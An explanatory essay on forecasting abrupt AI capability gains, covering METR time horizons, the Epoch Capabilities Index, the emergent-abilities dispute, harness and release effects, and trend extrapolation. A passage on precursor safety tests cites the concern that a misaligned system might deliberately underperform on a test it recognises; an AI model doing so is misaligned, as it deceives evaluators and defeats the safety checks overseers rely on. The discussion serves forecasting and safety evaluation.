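# Forecasting abrupt gains in AI capability from short records without cycles

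## What a capability jump is, and how short the record is

A capability jump is an abrupt gain in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, far above what the earlier trend predicted. Many researchers call it a discontinuity. The likelihood of such jumps matters to anyone planning around AI progress, because a plan built for gradual change leaves little time to react if one release brings a year or two of progress. Forecasters of rare events normally rely on repetition. Insurers, for example, have seen many thousands of house fires. AI progress offers very little repetition, because the usable measurements start around 2023, only the few models that set a new best score add to them, and they follow no regular cycle.

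### Putting capability on a scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run different AI models on the same benchmark and compare the percentage of tasks each gets right. A capability series puts such measurements on one scale and orders them by the models' release dates. A single benchmark makes a poor series because it can only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. Once every new model scores close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer separate them, and on a benchmark hard enough for the newest models, all the old ones score zero. Two measures avoid this problem in different ways.

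METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure. METR recruited software engineers to attempt 228 tasks, typically about four attempts per task, and averaged the successful times (with a geometric mean) to get each task's "human time". For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure. Each AI then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve of success against human time. In METR's original version the curve is

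log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

where a higher a means a more capable model and b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the log-odds reach zero, so log2(human time) = a/b. Take an invented model with a = 3 and b = 0.5. Its horizon is 2^6 = 64 minutes. On 16-minute tasks it would succeed 73% of the time, and on 256-minute tasks 27%.

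The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI spends on it. The fit does not use release dates, so the steady doubling on METR's chart is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

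The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the other measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates it from many benchmarks combined, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out with researchers at Google DeepMind. The method gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes

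score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a percentage between 0 and 100. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Overlap makes this possible. If model A took benchmarks 1 and 2 while model B took 2 and 3, then benchmark 2 links them, and A and B land on one scale although they share only one test. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model before it gives a rating.

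The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the formula's scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In the 1 September 2026 edition, GPT-4 scored 126.2, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162.5. It is harder to identify what the index leaves out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores.

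### How many months early

An ECI point has no natural meaning, so the size of a jump is easier to understand as the time the old trend would have taken to reach the same level.

size in years = (observed value − predicted value) / earlier yearly gain

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that rate, a model that scores 5 points above the trend is a jump of 5/14 = 0.36 years, which means it arrived about four months early.

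Time horizons grow by doubling, so the subtraction must use their logarithms. A model with four times the predicted horizon is two doublings ahead, which is 7.2 months early if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

The formula compares a model with a forecast. Comparing it with the previous record holder instead is often misleading. The o1 model beat its predecessor, o1-mini, by 6 points, but it was only about 1.7 points above Epoch's trend line, or six weeks early. The trend had risen by almost 4 points in the 96 days between the two releases, and o1-mini had started a little below the line. No other record model between September 2024 and June 2026 was further above the line.

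A larger case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September trend line gives 168.0 for that week, so Fable 5.2 was 6 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. That excess is more than three times o1's, but the comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Epoch fitted the line to o1 and the other early models, and a line runs closer to the points it was fitted to. Epoch also changed its scoring method in between, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. Allowing for an error of 1 point either way, Fable 5.2 came between four and six months early.

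Fable 5.2's score of 174 was just inside the upper edge of Epoch's 90% band for the next record model, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1 that week. Whether that counts as "far above" the trend depends on the cut-off for a jump, and people will reasonably choose different ones. Fable 5.2 falls well short of a cut-off of one year of progress on the trend, which would be 14 points.

The answer also depends on the yearly gain used as the divisor and on measurement error in the model's own score. Epoch AI has estimated a gain of about 8 points a year for the period before April 2024, and at that rate the same 6 points would count as nine months of progress. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, the record holder in April 2026, is 159.0 to 164.9, which is about 3 points either way, or two and a half months of progress.

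### One high score, several explanations

A reading above the trend can fit different patterns. In the invented series below, readings come six months apart, and the old trend rises 5 points between readings, or 10 a year.

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 |
| Slope change | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 | 175 |
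| Single noisy point | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 130 | 125 | 130 | 135 |
| Steady progress | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 | 130 | 135 |

A level shift is a one-off step up, after which progress resumes at the old rate. The series gets one year ahead of the old trend at reading 5 and stays one year ahead. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, so the lead keeps growing, from one year at reading 5 to four years at reading 8. A noisy point reflects luck or a quirk of the test, and the next reading falls back to the old trend.

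At reading 5, all three series are at 130, and no statistical method can tell them apart from these numbers alone. Distinguishing them requires readings 6 and 7. We are in roughly the same position with Fable 5.2, and Bogaart and colleagues were right to call its score "just one data point".

Noise distorts a series of frontier records more, meaning models that score higher than every earlier model. A lucky score of 130 sets a record, but the accurate 125 that follows does not, and neither does the next 130, so the record series jumps and then stays flat until reading 8. Part of any new record is likely to be luck, because a model with an unlucky score is less likely to set one.

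A dispute about Anthropic's models shows the difference between a level shift and a slope change in real data. METR's staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026 with access to results from unreleased models. METR found that capabilities had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Either pattern could produce that ratio. If the old rate had never changed but a single step worth eleven months of progress had occurred during the year, the average rate over the year would also be 1.9 times the earlier one.

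The models that come after the step distinguish the two explanations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI), the newsletter writer thezvi granted that one could argue from the public models alone for a single step at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the internal models make that reading hard to defend because they continue to rise further above the old trend. This is the right kind of evidence for a slope change, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the material that METR had found most useful. METR also cautioned that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio of the new rate to the old one.

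The bottom row of the table contains no jump. But if a job needs a score of 118, the model cannot do it at reading 4 and can at reading 5, so an employer who tests once a year may see a useless tool become useful between one test and the next. The work-week horizon that Faisal described is an example. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of five takes 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months at the current pace, and can happen without any change in the trend. Such crossings can matter a great deal to the people affected. Predicting them requires a forecast of the trend and a good guess about where the threshold lies, whereas a jump is by definition a gain that the trend does not predict.

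### Few records, and fewer independent ones

The ECI ranked 198 models in June 2026, according to the news site ProPakistani. Most of them are small, cheap or late models that trailed the best of their day, so they provide little evidence of how the frontier moves. Epoch AI's table has only 18 frontier records, meaning models that beat every earlier score, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 bring the count to 20 over three years and eight months.

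Even those 20 records partly depend on one another. OpenAI made 13 of the first 18, so one company's methods and release habits shape much of the series. Some records also come from closely related models, such as GPT-5 Pro, which followed GPT-5 by two months and beat it by 0.3 points. Releases cluster even more closely below the frontier. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna together on 9 July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as a single underlying model with different safeguards, so a chart that plotted both would show one event twice.

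Models released close together tend to share training methods, data and hardware. If a new technique lifts one of them above the trend, it probably lifts its siblings too, and a benchmark that happens to suit one will probably suit the others. A standard formula shows how much this costs. When n readings have errors with a common correlation r, they carry as much information about the average as

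n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent readings. Three siblings with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) are worth 3/2.6, or 1.15 models. Someone who counts them as three will be far too confident.

A second measure of capability lengthens the record only a little, because it mostly covers the same models. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the scores predict the logarithm of the horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their conversion formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours. This agreement is reassuring about the measures, and a second scale can expose an error in a score. Going further back does not help much either, because Epoch AI, which extended the index to December 2021, advised caution with any estimate from before 2023.

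The series is short in both its number of readings and the years it covers. There are enough readings to estimate a straight line, and Epoch's line fits its 13 reasoning-era records closely, but there are far too few to also estimate how noisy the readings are and how often the line itself breaks. If jumps of some kind happened at random once a decade on average, a series covering three years and eight months would contain none about 69% of the time. A forecaster should therefore expect to see no jumps in a series this short, even if they do happen at that rate.

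### No season to learn from

Some short series are still easy to forecast because they repeat. Ten years of monthly sales at a toy shop include ten Decembers, so the owner can estimate when the rush comes and how much it varies. Elections are rarer, but the law fixes many of their dates, and after each one pollsters can compare their last surveys with the count.

A capability series is non-cyclical, meaning it has no repeating pattern that a forecaster could use to tell when the next change is due. The gaps between the 18 ECI records range from 16 to 352 days. Even if companies released models on a regular schedule, a forecaster would learn only when to expect the next model, and most new models are not jumps.

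People often describe the history of AI as a cycle. Enthusiasm and funding have fallen sharply twice, in what researchers call AI winters. The usual accounts date the start of the first to about 1974, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of the field for the British research council, and the second to about 1987, when the market collapsed for expert systems (programs built from specialists' hand-written rules) and the special computers that ran them. Booms preceded both, and a much larger boom is under way now, which raises the question of whether another winter is due.

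Two winters give one interval, 13 years, and one interval gives no idea of the spread. Taken literally it put the next winters in 2000 and 2013, and by 2013 the present boom in deep learning had begun. Some accounts add an earlier episode, the cut in American funding for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. That makes two intervals, of 8 and 13 years, with an average of 10.5. Assume that the intervals follow a bell curve. The 90% prediction range for the next one is then

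10.5 ± 6.31 × 3.54 × √1.5 = 10.5 ± 27 years

where 3.54 is the standard deviation of the two intervals and 6.31 is the multiplier that statisticians use when only two values are available. The lower end is negative, which is absurd, and the upper end is about 38 years. Counted from 1987, the estimate allows the next winter to begin at any time up to 2025. It excludes almost nothing.

A short record can be enough for a forecast if a theory explains the timing. Edmond Halley needed only three sightings of his comet to predict its return, because Newton's theory of gravity explained why it should come back at nearly equal intervals. The theory of AI winters holds that results fall short of promises until funders lose patience. This is plausible and may well describe what ends a boom, but it doesn't specify how long funders will wait. Winters are also swings in money and attention. Nobody has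 measured the systems of 1974 and GPT-5 on the same scale, so even a proven funding cycle would not show whether capability moved with it or predict when capability would jump.

### A forecast that can fail

Without a cycle, a forecaster cannot sensibly name the date of the next jump, but can give a probability for a stated event by a stated date. For example, the event could be that on 1 January 2027 Epoch's index lists a publicly released model with a score of 184 or more. The September trend line is at 170 on that date, so 184 means a jump of one year. The forecast should also name the scoring method, because Epoch changed its method in November 2026. No outcome would count against a forecast that "a big jump could come soon". "An AI will complete a two-week task by June" is as easy to check as the Epoch forecast, but steady progress could make it true, so a good record on such questions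 would be little evidence of skill at forecasting jumps.

Once the date has passed, anyone can score the forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 or 0.64.

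Under this rule, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a rule proper, and it can be used to score statistical methods as well as people. Nguyen and Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating the time horizon. They fitted each version to part of METR's data and scored its predictions on the data they had held back.

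It takes many questions to show that one forecaster of rare events is better than another. Suppose that a kind of jump has a true probability of 5% a year, and that one forecaster always says 5% and another always says 10%. On average, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0025 per question, but the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.022. It would take about 300 independent questions for the first forecaster's expected lead to reach two standard errors. The field has far fewer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), listed the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

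They also advised governments to tie their plans to concrete, observable triggers, and gave two examples: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems having "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. A tester could check the software trigger with a set of timed projects. The research trigger needs a clearer definition before anyone could score a forecast about it, since two honest judges may disagree about what counts as substantial.

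## Jumps that come from the measuring scale

A score can jump while the model improves steadily. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

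Raising the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 11 percentage points to the success rate on the whole task. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 is half as large an increase, but it adds 49 points. Anyone who sees only the bottom row will think that the model failed at the task for a long time and then suddenly learned it. A straight line through the first few values of that row would miss the rise, but a forecaster who had the top row could have predicted it.

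### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic is central to a dispute that began in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measured size mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero up to about 2 × 10^22 operations and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations scored no better than chance, whereas models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 scored far higher.

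A long run of failures on a test can be poor evidence about how the next model will do. Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell apart the meanings of a word, is one example. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed it, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed with the same general design and roughly eight times the compute.

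In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these leaps come from the choice of metric. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If an answer has L tokens and the scoring demands an exact match, accuracy is roughly the per-token accuracy to the power L, as in the table above. They rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. On this metric, scores improved steadily with model size instead of leaping. They also generated more test problems, and on these even the smallest models scored above chance under the original exact-match rule.

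Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One was exact match. The other gives a model 1 point if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. BIG-Bench also offers many chances to find a leap by luck, because it combines at least 220 tasks with about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. (The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000.)

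Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were assigning higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a model to produce many correct tokens in a row. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by showing that the jumps in Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. They did not claim that real emergent abilities are impossible, and they acknowledged that token errors are not really independent.

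Wei and colleagues plotted ability mainly against training compute, and Schaeffer and colleagues plotted it against the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). A capability series is ordered by release date instead. A threshold in compute or size produces a jump over time only if one release is below the threshold and the next is well above it.

### What later work concluded

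The choice of metric explains many jumps but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' progress by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by compute. It tested partly trained models on the exams MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a jump on MMLU and on a test of common sense, even with a continuous metric.

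Results on long problems fit the metric explanation better. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on a Korean reasoning test, where scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 training operations and then rose sharply. A regression on the weaker models predicted how well the five best would do at every intermediate step, but failed at the last step, which in one part of the test was a simple division. Smaller models can also do division, so the paper's explanation that small errors accumulate across steps seems right to me for this test.

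A third explanation is random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, models that could do the task and models that could not. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

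The same thing happened when they reset the last layers of a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20% every copy could at least produce valid answers. This may also explain why finer metrics do not always remove the leap on MMLU. A model that has not learned to answer with a letter gives the correct letter little probability, even if it has learned the subject.

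This matters to forecasters because companies train very few models at the largest size. Suppose that four successive sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of learning a skill (invented figures), and that a company trains one model at each. The chance that the first success comes at the first size is 20%, at the second 32%, at the third 29% and at the fourth 15%. In the remaining 4% of cases, no model learns the skill. Although the chance of success rises evenly with size, the company sees an abrupt gain at a date nobody could have predicted. Zhao and colleagues worked with small or partly reset models, so it is still unknown whether the largest models vary as much.

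*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length, and takes them as signs of a real reorganisation inside the model. Scoring can't easily explain these breaks, but this evidence also comes from small models. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested. On the evidence so far, a forecaster who sees a jump on a long task with all-or-nothing scoring should suspect the metric first. The metric is a less likely cause on a multiple-choice test, where it is worth checking whether the models have learned the format.

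### When ten times longer is only a little harder

METR's time horizons have no all-or-nothing threshold of this kind, because they come from a curve through many tasks. But METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in October 2026. Their first model is

log-odds of success = a − b × f(log2(human time))

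where each AI has its own a, all AIs share b, and f is a flexible curve that may bend but never fall. They fitted it to METR's results for 26 AIs. The curve came out close to a straight line over most of its length and nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI.

Suppose, using invented slopes, that each doubling of human time adds 0.25 units of difficulty inside the flat range and 1 unit outside it. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes, inside the range, takes 3.3 doublings and requires about 0.8 more units of ability. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, outside the range, also takes 3.3 doublings but requires 3.3 more units. If ability grows steadily, the first tenfold gain takes a quarter as long as the second, and the chart shows rapid growth followed by a slowdown.

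Their second model gives each task its own difficulty, which varies around the curve f. Tasks from the same family, such as variations on one programming exercise, tend to be easier or harder together. The model also allows for repeated attempts by one AI at the same task to have similar results, which they often do. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have ended in all successes or all failures, but 83% did.

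To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. They compared the predictions with those of a straight-line version on 12 measures, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new models had better point estimates on all 12. The advantage came largely from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs it was too small to distinguish from noise.

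The correction therefore matters most for the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the straight and curved versions give almost the same success rates. The correction also does not overturn METR's trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's ability a directly and rescaled it suitably, it matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where minutes are a poor unit for measuring it.

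### Floors, ceilings and harnesses

On a percentage scale, progress looks slow near 0% and 100% and fast in between. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score covered nearly the whole range in 14 months. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

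Suppose anyway that ability rose evenly over those months, meaning that the log-odds of solving a problem went up by equal amounts in equal times. Scores at equal intervals would be 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 97.6%. The score rises 38 points in the second interval and 9 in the last, although ability rises at the same rate in both. Even a real jump in mathematical ability beyond Astra's level would add at most 2.4 points.

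A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model, gives it tools and manages its memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve, but the best AI score in March 2026 was 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 62.7% for Astra on its standard harness. On the same day it reported 99.9% for the same model on a second harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The best earlier result, from Claude Opus 5 in July, was 30.2%. A chart comparing that result with the 99.9% would show more than twice the like-for-like gain.

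Sometimes a better harness accounts for the whole gain. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. From such cases Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. An improvement in the harness can therefore look like a jump in the model in a capability series, unless someone reruns the older models with the new tools.

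METR also has a ceiling problem, because it has few long tasks. The longest in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take people about 30 hours. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard them as robust, so a chart showing only one of them would overstate METR's certainty.

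A small change in measured success can double a long horizon. METR's original formula with a = 5 and b = 0.5 gives a horizon of 2^10 minutes, or 17 hours. If a rises to 5.5, the horizon doubles to 34 hours, but success on 17-hour tasks rises only from 50% to 62%. With eight tasks of about that length, this means solving five instead of four. Shorter tasks make the estimate somewhat more stable, but they add little because a strong model passes most of them. The work-week horizon that Faisal reported is longer than any task in the older suite, so it must rest either on newer tasks or on extending the curve. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond its present range, and no one can tell from the shorter tasks whether it will.

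### Models the public has not seen

Release decisions can create jumps even when the test doesn't. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 14 ECI points a year, the rate of Epoch's trend, and the company normally releases each model six months after finishing it. The public series rises at the same rate, half a year late. If the company then releases one model as soon as it is ready, that model lands 7 points above the public trend and appears six months early, although the company's internal rate of progress never changed. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above Epoch's line.

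Withholding a model has a different effect. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. When a company skips a release and brings out the next model after the usual delay, that model falls on the old trend line. It still looks like a jump compared with the last public record, or with a flatter trend fitted to the months without a release. Outsiders could correct for both effects if they knew when each model was finished, but companies seldom publish that date.

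### Forecasting from below the threshold

If an ability is improving before its score jumps, a more sensitive measure might detect the improvement. The simplest such measure is a finer score, such as accuracy per step or the probability that a model assigns to the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that finer scores reveal progress that coarse ones miss, but they did so after the fact. In the Korean test, which came closer to a forecast, the regression got the intermediate steps right but the final answer wrong. Converting a step-level forecast into a success rate also magnifies its errors. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.90 per step on a ten-step task predicts 35% success, but if the true accuracy is 0.93, the model succeeds 48% of the time.

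Another approach is to run the model many times and look for rare successes. Their number falls off quickly. If the true success rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one success in 100 independent samples is

1 − 0.9999^100 = 1.0%

so 100 samples miss it 99 times out of 100. Even 10,000 samples find a success only 63% of the time, and it takes about 30,000 to reach 95%. A result of 0 out of 100 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate up to about 3%. On a ten-step task, 3% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.70 per step and 1 in 10,000 to an accuracy of 0.40. These are very different distances from a usable model, and 100 failures cannot tell them apart.

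It is also better to spread samples over many tasks than to sample one task repeatedly, because success rates can differ between tasks, as the high agreement between repeated attempts in METR's data suggests. An average success rate of 1 in 10,000 may mean that the model solves one in every hundred tasks 1% of the time and never solves the rest. A tester who uses every sample on a task the model never solves will find no successes, however long the test runs.

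Snell and colleagues tried to bring the threshold within reach of weaker models. They fine-tuned models that were still guessing, which means that they trained them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, that is, at an earlier stage of development, and the more examples they get, the earlier it happens. Snell and colleagues described the loss at which improvement begins as

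E = k × (log D)^m + C

where D is the number of examples and k, m and C are constants. They fitted the formula to fine-tuned models and then set D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning.

They fitted it only to models with 3 billion parameters, none of which had clearly passed the threshold, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests the forecast was within 0.1 units of loss of the true threshold, which was their criterion for success. They then removed the strongest of the small models to see how early the method would have worked.

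| Test | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 |

A developer that quadruples its compute every year would get about a year's warning in the best case and less than six months in the worst. One GSM8K forecast also narrowly failed, although an earlier one with less data had succeeded. These forecasts are backtests on thresholds that larger models had already crossed. Snell and colleagues made one forward prediction, that Meta's LLaMA 2 series would start to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion, so the prediction is untested. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's success in predicting performance at 1,000 times the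 compute on a task that its smaller models could already sometimes do. Nobody has come close to predicting that far ahead from models that are still below the threshold.

The method also assumes that later models differ from earlier ones mainly in size and amount of training data. Snell and colleagues caution that it may not work for other architectures or training methods, or for agents, which must combine many skills.

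Safety policies rely more on precursor tests. The developer picks an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, tests for it at intervals, and treats further scaling as safe as long as the easier ability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires a wide enough gap between the two abilities, and that nobody has shown the gap exists. They argue this without counting past hits and misses, but the ten-step task shows how such a test can fail. If the precursor is a similar five-step task with an alarm at 50% success, a model with a success rate of 0.8 per step completes 33% of the precursor tasks and doesn't trigger the alarm. If the next model reaches 0.95 per step, it completes 77% of them and triggers the alarm, but by then it also completes 60% of the full tasks.

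More frequent testing would fix that example, but it would not help if a single advance, such as a new training method or a better harness, produced both abilities at once. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned system might deliberately do badly on a test it recognised. A positive result on a precursor test can give an early warning, but a negative result is weak evidence about the next model unless the gap has held up across several earlier generations.

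### When usable success arrives suddenly

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it growing smoothly. The smooth measure is usually the better one for a forecaster to extrapolate. But Snell and colleagues note that in many practical settings people care about an all-or-nothing outcome. For example, a program with nine correct steps and one fatal error does not run.

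An employer's staff might need ten hours to do a ten-step task and one hour to check an AI's attempt at it. If the attempt fails, they do the work themselves. With an AI that has a 0.5 chance of getting each step right, the task takes 11 hours on average, one more than without it. At 0.8 it takes 9.9 hours, which saves about four minutes, and at 0.95 it takes 5 hours, which halves the work. As accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the employer goes from having almost no reason to use the system to having a very good one.

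The turning point comes earlier for someone who can check attempts automatically and repeat them easily. An attacker trying to break into a computer system finds out at once whether an attempt worked. If the model has a 0.8 chance of getting each step right, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 90% of the time. A model that saves the employer only four minutes may therefore already be seriously dangerous in an attacker's hands.

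## Extending a trend and sizing its error

Before anyone can say whether a gain was a jump, forecasters have to extend the earlier trend. There are two standard ways to do it, and they differ in what they assume happens after a surprise. The first is regression on a fixed line:

y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Here y_t is the reading in year t (or its logarithm, if the quantity grows by doubling), μ is the yearly gain, and e_t is a shock that affects only that year. Because shocks don't accumulate, a forecaster who knew the trend line exactly would make no larger errors ten years ahead than one year ahead.

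The second is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each reading now starts from the previous one. A shock n_t stays in the series for good, and later shocks add to it.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, 6 points above Epoch's trend line, which was at 168 and rising by 14 points a year. Extending the fixed line gives 182 for November 2027, or slightly more if the line is refitted with the new score. The random walk adds the same 14 points to the latest score and gives 188. It in effect treats the 6-point gap as a lasting shift in level, whereas the fixed line treats it as noise, and neither method allows for a change in slope.

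### Where the error formula comes from

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the random walk to forecast the costs of technologies and worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. The forecaster has m past yearly steps and estimates the drift as their average, which is simply the last reading minus the first, divided by m. The forecast for τ years ahead is the last reading plus τ times that average. It can go wrong in two ways:

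error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

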